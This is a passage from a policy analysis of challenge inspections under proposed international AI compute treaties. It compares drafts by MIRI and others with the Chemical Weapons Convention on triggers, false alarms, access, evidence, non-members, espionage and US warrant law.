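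But Russia probably could not have blocked a request. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, counts 12 members of the OPCW's council that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the airstrikes. By his calculation, 11 were enough to prevent the three-quarters vote needed to stop an inspection. He argues that the United States should have requested an inspection of the Barzah research centre near Damascus, which the coalition hit with 76 missiles. OPCW inspectors had seen nothing improper there the previous November. But Syria had more than five weeks' notice of their first visit, in early 2017, partly because it had postponed the visit on security grounds.

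A state's patron can still make requesting an inspection less attractive. Greengarden quotes Laura Holgate, a former American official, who warned that if the OPCW went into Syria and found nothing, Russia could use the result to discredit the organization. Syria might also have refused to admit the inspectors, and Russia could then have blocked the Security Council from punishing Syria.

Other cases fit the theory less well. Tucker points out in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* (2007) that the United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violations without requesting an inspection in any of them. China and Russia are great powers themselves and need no patron. Tucker lists several reasons for not requesting an inspection that would apply to almost any suspect, and an automatic trigger would remove only some of them.

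| Reason not to request an inspection | Would an automatic trigger help? |
|---|---|
| The request may reveal secret intelligence | Yes, if the monitoring data are enough on their own |
| The accused state may demand an inspection in return | Yes, because no state made the request |
| The request may worsen relations with the accused state | Partly; the accused may still blame whoever supplied the data |
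| Inspectors may find nothing | No, and false alarms would make this more common |
| The council may block the request | Only if the treaty takes away the council's vote |

Tucker adds that the right becomes politically harder to use the longer it goes unused. The Arms Control Association (2021) therefore urged states to set a precedent. Successive review conferences have asked the OPCW's staff to stay ready, according to the OPCW, but no government has yet requested a challenge inspection. The automatic trigger has an advantage here, because a visit would be a less serious accusation if data prompted inspections several times a year.

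### A thousand false alarms a year

Too many inspections could also be a problem. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the network monitored 2,000 sites and wrongly flagged each of them in 1% of weeks:

2,000 × 0.01 × 52 = 1,040 false alarms a year

That is 20 false alarms a week. If each led to a visit by ten inspectors who needed a week including travel, 200 inspectors would be in the field at any time, and the OPCW has only about 100. The IAEA carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year, so a thousand visits would not be impossible, but most IAEA activities are planned checks at declared facilities. A country with a quarter of the sites would face 260 false alarms a year, compared with the book draft's limit of 20 inspections.

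If two sites broke the rules during the year and the network detected both, only about one alarm in 500 would point to a violation. Operators and inspectors would soon learn to expect false alarms, which would help a government planning a forbidden run.

The agency could require two warning signs before acting, such as unusual electricity use and unusual network traffic. If the signs were independent and each had a 1% false alarm rate, there would be about ten false alarms a year. In practice, the two signs would often occur together, for instance when a data centre took on a large new customer. The agency would also miss more violations. If each sign appeared independently in 80% of violations, both would appear in only 64%.

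Analysts could instead examine each alarm and ask the operator for an explanation. If they could dismiss 95% of the false alarms, about 50 inspections a year would remain, which seems manageable. But if they needed three days to review an alarm, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP before they finished.

The right would also no longer be fully automatic, and much would depend on who employed the analysts. If member states reviewed the alarms, they would argue over each one much as they would over an accusation. Agency staff would be more neutral, though governments would put pressure on them. One compromise would be to let staff dismiss an alarm only for published reasons. Any alarm they did not dismiss would lead to an inspection unless three quarters of the council objected, the same threshold as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

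### Who sets the trigger

What counts as an anomaly depends on what the treaty forbids, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not specify. If the treaty capped training compute, the trigger could be a cluster running at full load long enough to reach the cap. A ban on dangerous capabilities would be much harder to monitor this way because, as they note, the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and electricity readings would not distinguish between them.

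In the proposal, AI capabilities are also expected to change every 6 to 24 months, so the agency would have to keep revising its inspection rules. Each revision would give powerful states a chance to make inspections harder to trigger. A government that could not block an inspection of its ally might still have got the threshold raised a year earlier, in a technical committee that few people were watching.

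States with little influence over the threshold would instead worry about repeated false alarms, and would want a quick way to challenge them, which the Uppsala proposal does not include. *Who Watches the Watchers*, a forum essay that draws on 128 agreements from the same database, finds that the power to monitor and the burden of compliance have tended to rise together, while the power to contest a finding has lagged behind.

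### Sites outside the network

The CTBTO's stations can detect an explosion at an undeclared site because the shock waves travel through the ground and across borders. Computing produces no comparable signal. A hidden cluster would send no operating data to the network, and if it had no outside customers, it would leave no trace in cloud traffic either.

The suspected government may control the grid data, and export records would not identify a specific site. But if those records showed that chips were missing, that could still trigger a useful response, such as a requirement to account for them within a set time.

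The automatic right to inspect would therefore work best at data centres the agency already knew about, where routine inspectors might have access anyway. For a secret site, the first clue would probably still come from an informant or another state's satellite. Andersson Sundén and colleagues keep inspections at a state's request, but such a request implies an accusation, which they wanted to avoid.

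### Who would do the inspecting

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fewer private employers compete for chemists and nuclear engineers. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years of service, and already loses experienced people as a result. A limit might do less harm for AI, because technical knowledge goes out of date quickly, but many inspectors would leave to work for the companies whose data centres they had recently inspected.

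Some inspectors could be technicians rather than leading engineers, since counting chips and checking seals may be enough at an undeclared site. The agency would need scarcer skills to judge whether an alarm was false or what a training run was for, and it would face those questions constantly because monitoring data would trigger inspections automatically.

Paying the 200 inspectors in the example $130,000 each would cost $26 million a year. At $500,000 each, the cost would be $100 million, more than the OPCW's whole budget of €83 million (about $91 million). Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria. A large contributor to an AI agency could also slow down inspections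 by withholding payment, without voting against any of them.

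## The proposals compared, and what none of them settles

Six proposals would create some form of international inspection for AI sites. The table compares their rules on challenge inspections with those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A dash means the proposal leaves the point open.

| Proposal | Who may request | Who approves | Notice | Access inside | Inspectors | Yearly limit | Penalties |
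|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty (2023) | – | – | – | – | "Independent evaluators" | – | Referral to the UN Security Council |
| Belfield's agency (2024) | – | – | – | Routine checks of racks only | Agency staff | – | Loss of chip imports |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | – | – | – | – | Perhaps an international institution | – | – |
| Book draft (2025) | Any member, or the council itself | Majority of a council of 15 | 24 hours | – | Agency officials accepted by both sides | 20 per state | Council's choice, by majority |
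| US–China draft (2025) | Any member, or the council itself | The US and China together | 24 hours | – | Inspectors accepted by both sides | 20 per state | Council's choice, by consensus |
| Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) | Any member, or an automatic trigger | – | – | – | Staff of a new agency | – | – |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object | 12 hours | Managed access | OPCW staff from neither country | None | Sanctions recommended by the members' conference |

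All the numbers in the AI rows come from the two MIRI drafts. In effect, one team has written a challenge inspection clause for AI, and nobody has published an alternative to compare it with.

No AI proposal specifies what inspectors could access during a challenge inspection, so the table's access column is empty for all of them. The 2024 survey and the two long studies of 2025 examine most closely what inspectors could check, but they are not in the table because they don't include treaty clauses. MIRI's drafters did write clauses, but these don't cover what inspectors could access once inside a site.

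Older treaties are of limited help here. Chennery and colleagues found that inspectors from international bodies usually get access to broad areas, while inspectors sent by one state to another get a closer look at particular items. An AI inspection would need both kinds of access, because the team has to find the right hall and then identify the machines in it.

### What inspectors may do inside

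Neither Article X in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* nor its counterpart in the US–China draft lists what inspectors may do once they are inside a site. If they found rows of servers in a rented hall in Inner Mongolia, for example, they would want to count the chips, read the logs, copy any trained model and question the staff. Their hosts could object to each of these.

Counting chips is the hardest activity to refuse, because the visit would be pointless without it. The US–China draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to memory as well as speed, so a cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory exceeds it. A cluster of twenty 80-gigabyte A100s, an older Nvidia chip, has the computing capacity of only about six H100s, but its 1,600 gigabytes of memory would put it over the limit. Chips in separate buildings can also form one cluster if the links between their machines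 carry more than 25 gigabits per second. Inspectors would therefore need to open cabinets, read model and serial numbers, and follow cables.

Governments may accept physical inspection. The blog post *If you can't trust, then verify* assumes that rivals can agree to it but will not risk the theft of their models or data. If so, they would not give inspectors access to logs or models.

Negotiators could borrow rules for logs from the US–China draft. Before a state starts a training run large enough to need monitoring, it must show the CTB all the training code and data. The CTB's staff view the data under supervision, the system records who has seen what, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. Scher and colleagues wrote these rules for declared sites, but one sentence in Article X could extend them to suspected sites.

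Models are more difficult. For the same monitored runs, the state must give the CTB copies of the model on request, including the finished version. Article X imposes no such duty, so a government that trains a model in secret could argue that it need not hand it over, unlike one that trains legally. But a right to copy models at suspected sites would be dangerous, because a government could request an inspection to obtain its rival's best model, and the CTB would have to share whatever it received with both Washington and Beijing.

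A compromise would leave the model where it is. Inspectors could take a hash of the files and lock the drives under both governments' seals. They could then test the model on site. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues consider three ways to run such tests:

- Fixed software gives away the least, but its authors have to foresee every question.
- Human auditors can follow up a strange result, but they remember what they saw.
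- AI agents can also follow up, and the two sides can wipe the agents' memory afterwards.

Baker and colleagues were unsure in 2025 when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Agents have improved a great deal since, so capability is now less of an obstacle than trust. The United States and China would each be unlikely to let the other's model examine its secrets unless it could be certain that only the agreed result would get out.

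Some chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which is meant to provide that certainty by running an agreed program on data that neither side can otherwise see. In a pilot with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute has used it to test an AI system. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could hack current versions.

Managed access to a computer system could follow the design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. This design discloses only information both sides agreed on beforehand, and confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Engineers could fit it to existing hardware. But somebody has to install the equipment and check the wiring before the work begins, which nobody will have done at a secret site. Inspectors there would have to bring their own devices and get their hosts' permission to plug them in.

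Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) called for private, secure and affordable ways to check hardware once inspectors have access to it. Engineers have since designed several for declared data centres, but these are not portable kits for surprise visits, and none of the proposals describes such a kit.

Questioning staff needs the least technology. Article IX of the US–China draft covers interviews with people who have worked on restricted research or now work close to it, which would probably exclude an electrician who knows when a data hall began to draw full power. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview anyone who works at a facility, with the host's officials present, and the host may object to irrelevant questions. An AI treaty could copy that rule almost word for word. But few employees would volunteer anything with an official in the room,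 so the interviews might be useful mainly for finding contradictions between their answers.

### Military and intelligence data centres

Article VII of the US–China draft lets the CTB treat data centres differently according to how likely they are to be used for AI and how sensitive they are for national security. A more sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security rules for those who enter. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that some of their computers exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents but are used for work unrelated to AI. The CTB would still have to establish that nobody was using those computers for dangerous AI work.

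These rules apply to declared clusters, and the draft does not connect them to challenge inspections. Suppose a Chinese signals intelligence centre has declared 2,000 H100-equivalents and accepted automated monitoring in its main hall. An informant then reports a second, undeclared hall in the same compound. If the lighter rules cover the whole compound, a declared military site becomes the best place to hide a cluster. If they end as soon as someone requests a challenge inspection, the intelligence service has good reason not to declare the site.

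Inspectors could learn something without entering a site. The American inspectors at Votkinsk could weigh departing vehicles and scan some of them, but could not enter the missile factory. Scher and colleagues suggest that similar monitoring around a data centre could pick up power use, heat and network traffic. They concede that this would provide only clues, and that reasonable assurance would probably require cameras, features on the chips or inspectors inside.

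Inspecting cables might be a better compromise. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model required much faster links between chips than running a finished one. If an intelligence service connected its chips with slow cables, inspectors could check just the cables, without learning what the chips were computing. This would work only as long as training needed fast links, which is one reason the draft bans research into training methods that could evade monitoring.

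The draft also has a blunter rule, which requires owners to switch off any set of chips about which the CTB decides it cannot get enough assurance. Inspectors or another approved method must confirm that the chips stay off. In the example, the intelligence service would have to choose between admitting inspectors to the compound and losing the use of its chips. But China could veto the CTB's decision, as the United States could for an American site, so the rule would bind every government except the two most important ones. It would also be hard to apply to a second hall whose existence China denied.

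Somebody also has to decide which sites are sensitive, or a government could attach the label to an ordinary commercial data centre on the day an inspection request arrived. Negotiators could prevent this by having each state list a limited number of sensitive sites when it joins. The UN made a similar arrangement with Iraq in February 1998, agreeing to special rules for eight presidential sites, including that diplomats would escort the inspectors. The first visits began more than four weeks later, and the inspectors found many of the buildings cleared out. Listed sites would therefore need the same 24-hour deadline as all other sites.

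Scher and colleagues warn that unequal treatment could damage the agreement if other countries think it unfair. India, for example, might ask why its military data centres should be more open than China's. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a neutral data centre for checking encrypted records. This could make equal treatment possible at declared sites, but the second hall in the example would send it no records.

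### Evidence after a run has stopped

At a secret site, the chips alone prove a violation, but the penalty may depend on what they were used for. Idle chips might be confiscated, while a finished model above the limit could lead to sanctions or an attack. At a declared site accused of an illegal run, proving a violation requires evidence of the run itself.

Suppose a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s completed an illegal run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours last week and has since returned to permitted work. At about 14 megawatts, the run would have used about 390 megawatt-hours of electricity. Wasil and colleagues suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors could convert energy records into an estimate of total computation. Inspectors could use those records to rule out such a run at a site that had used much less than 390 megawatt-hours. They could not use them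 to prove that this run took place, because the cluster uses about 10,000 megawatt-hours in a normal month and the run would account for only 4% of that.

The model would not settle the matter either, even if inspectors found it. A common estimate of the computation used in training is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The file shows how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens it was trained on. Inspectors could test the model's capabilities against those of other models its size, but a developer could attribute an unusually good result to better data.

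Inspectors would need records of the training itself. With the code, the data and some intermediate versions of the model, they could repeat parts of the run and check whether they got the same result. Computers do not always repeat a calculation exactly, because small rounding differences depend on the order of the operations. Baker and colleagues list six such problems that arise when running finished models, and think developers can eliminate all of them with fairly simple methods.

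The treaty would therefore need a rule on how long operators must keep their records. To protect privacy, Baker and colleagues suggest that the period could be short, perhaps only days, but that could be too short for a challenge inspection. Under the US–China draft, a request for clarification followed by an inspection could take seven and a half days, not counting the council's deliberations, so an operator required to keep records for only a week could legally destroy the evidence.

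The cost of storage does not justify deleting records quickly. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data a large model processes in storage for a month adds something like 0.01% to the cost of processing it, so keeping it for a year would add about 0.12%. Privacy is a more serious problem, since the records could include medical data or classified intelligence. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the records for a few months, encrypted and on the owner's territory, and to require the owner to stop all deletion once someone requests an inspection.

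Negotiators could also make missing records a violation in themselves. Inspectors would then have to prove only that the operator could not account for 28 hours of work by 10,000 chips, not that an illegal run took place. Daley describes a possible US–China agreement in which national law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records.

### Sites outside the agreement

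Article X of the US–China draft requires "the nation in which the site is present" to open a suspected site. Read literally, this wording includes countries that never joined, but a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent. For non-members, the draft relies on surveillance, which it encourages but does not require, and then on sanctions and force.

Both MIRI drafts are meant to limit the problem by keeping chips away from non-members. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would allow only members to own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The US–China draft has a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members. Neither rule would remove chips a country already had when the agreement began, and a few thousand would be enough.

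India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, but each accepts IAEA inspections at certain nuclear facilities, largely because foreign suppliers insisted on them. Exporters of AI chips could likewise sell to a non-member only if it accepted visits at short notice. Wasil and colleagues suggest adapting Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks how foreign buyers use American defence equipment before and after delivery, to AI hardware. A buyer that refused a visit would lose its supply of new chips and spare parts. Like Belfield's export ban, this threat would not deter a country that needed its chips for only one run.

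A different problem is that a company in a member state could rent 5,000 H100s over the internet from a data centre in a country outside the agreement. At $2 an hour per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use in their estimates, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $560,000 and take a little over two days. Many companies could pass that off as ordinary cloud spending.

The company's home government would be in breach if it permitted the run, because Article IV of the US–China draft covers everyone in a member's jurisdiction, wherever the chips are. Another member could request a challenge inspection of the company's offices. Inspectors would not have access to the chips used for the run, but they might find invoices, code and login records at the offices if the agreement gave them the right to look.

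Scher and colleagues considered a similar case in their notes on banned research, in which a company in one country employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Under the draft, each of the three states would be responsible for its part, which works only if all three are members.

The reverse case, in which a customer in a non-member state rents chips in a member state, is easier because the CTB is already monitoring the chips. The notes to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI* add that members could ban such customers from renting chips.

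When a customer's work on rented chips violates the agreement, it may be unclear whether to blame the customer or the owner of the chips. Baker and colleagues propose a duty to report. A cloud company or host government should usually notice a violation on its own machines before foreign inspectors do, so if it stays silent, others could treat it as complicit. A customer could get around this by dividing the work among three cloud companies, none of which would see a run above the limit. The companies would have to compare their records to detect it. Daley accepts that a real agreement would depend on help from the other countries that host chips and cloud services.

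### Requests made to spy or harass

An inspection is expensive for the site even if it finds nothing. If inspectors stopped 10,000 H100s for one day, the owner would lose about $480,000 at the same rental price. A rival could time a request for a company's busiest week, or target the hall where the company was about to train its next permitted model.

The MIRI drafts limit this risk through the council's vote, the yearly quota and each side's right to reject inspectors. But unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, they have no provision for charging a state that abuses its right to request inspections. An AI treaty could require the Requesting Party to deposit the losses expected from the inspection in advance, with a refund if the inspectors find a violation or the council judges that the request was reasonable. This would deter poor countries more than rich ones, so the agency might have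 to cover poor countries' deposits.

Espionage is harder to prevent, because a spy and an honest inspector would look at the same things. Daley draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures a rival also shows it weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis. He adds that better AI analysis makes this problem worse. An intelligence agency could use a seemingly harmless list of chip models, cable speeds and cooling equipment to estimate what a rival's next AI model will be able to do. Negotiators would have to decide what inspectors may write down as well as what they may see.

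The US–China draft requires inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but it offers no compensation and no court to a company whose secrets leak. Suppose an American company's training method appears at a Chinese competitor three months after an inspection. Because the CTB must share inspection results with both governments, the Chinese government might have obtained the information lawfully, and any violation would lie in what it did with the information afterward.

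Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, although a special commission can hear disputes about them. The US law implementing the convention partly fills this gap by allowing companies to sue the US government for damage that OPCW inspectors cause. For AI, such claims could be enormous, since a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Congress might hesitate to accept liability for inspectors whom China had helped to choose.

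### How inspectors would enter a private data centre

A treaty binds governments, but most American data centres belong to companies. Suppose the council has approved an inspection of a data centre in northern Virginia, and the owner refuses to let the inspectors in. The US government has 24 hours to get them in, but the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects the owner against unreasonable searches.

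Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 as a precedent for binding American companies to a treaty. Under the act, the government must first ask a site's owner or operator for consent to enter, which they may refuse for any reason or none. If they refuse, it can apply to a federal magistrate judge for a warrant, normally without the owner present. For a routine inspection, it needs an administrative warrant, for which it mainly has to show that it chose the site by reasonable criteria. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, for which it must show probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime and give the judge the Requesting Party's reasons for suspicion.

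This procedure would fit an AI treaty awkwardly. The MIRI drafts require "credible information", which may be a lower standard than probable cause, so a judge could refuse an inspection that the council had approved. China might have to let an American judge see secret intelligence or have its request fail. Probable cause also requires a crime, so Congress would first have to criminalize running an unregistered cluster.

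The automatic trigger proposed by Andersson Sundén and colleagues would have even more trouble, because if only one alarm in 500 pointed to a violation, as in the earlier illustration, an alarm alone would fall far short of probable cause. An administrative warrant might be possible if the agency applied the same published criteria to every data centre. American law could therefore make it easier to inspect a site selected by a formula than one that somebody suspects of a violation.

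Congress could try to avoid the need for warrants by making access a condition of a licence to run a large AI cluster. Scher and colleagues point out that the government already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present. But the Supreme Court has rarely exempted industries from the warrant requirement. In 2015 it said it had recognised only four as closely regulated enough to qualify: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. A licence condition also wouldn't reach secret clusters, because their operators would have no licence.

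Many data centres rent locked cages to dozens of customers, and a landlord generally cannot consent to a search of a tenant's space. A warrant for the suspect's cage would not cover the one next to it, even if a cable ran between them. The government could ask the judge for a wider warrant at the start, or return for another with the 24 hours still running.

If a US judge refused an inspection request, the United States would be in breach of the agreement as drafted. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for constitutional limits on searches, but the MIRI drafts do not. Chinese courts would be much less likely to block an inspection, so Beijing could come to see American legal delays as a pretext. A clause that allowed for constitutional limits would prevent a technical breach, but it would also give the United States an excuse that China lacked. Congress could reduce the problem by passing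 the entry law before the treaty took effect and keeping a judge on call for these requests.

### Which gaps are easiest to close

The table ranks the gaps from the easiest to close to the hardest.

| Gap | What would mostly close it | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests and leaked secrets | Drafting | Who pays for a very large loss |
| Entry to private sites | Drafting, mainly of national laws | Probable cause based on secret intelligence |
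| Access inside the site | Drafting for chips and staff, technical work for logs and models | Devices that both sides trust at a site nobody has prepared |
| Evidence after a run | Technical work, with a rule on keeping records | Sites that keep no records |
| Sites outside the agreement | A political bargain | Countries that already have enough chips |
| Military and intelligence sites | A political bargain | Undeclared halls inside secret compounds |

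Lawyers could write the missing clauses on costs, leaks, interviews and chip counts before any government takes up the idea. The technical work is slower, but it can also begin without a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that simple physical inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access to data centres. A willing company could admit a mock inspection team at a day's notice to test what the team could establish about a computing job that had finished the week before.

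Military sites, such as intelligence centres, come last because the United States and China have little to offer each other for access to them except the same access in return, and each may value keeping its own secrets more than learning its rival's. With a non-member, by contrast, either country can offer chips or threaten to withhold them.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends starting with an incomplete system whose legal powers and precedents would let governments close the gaps quickly once they had the will. An agreement with challenge inspections could follow this approach by exempting a short, fixed list of military sites at first and requiring the parties to review the list every year. A government planning to cheat could hide its chips at the exempt sites, but its rival would know to watch those sites by satellite.
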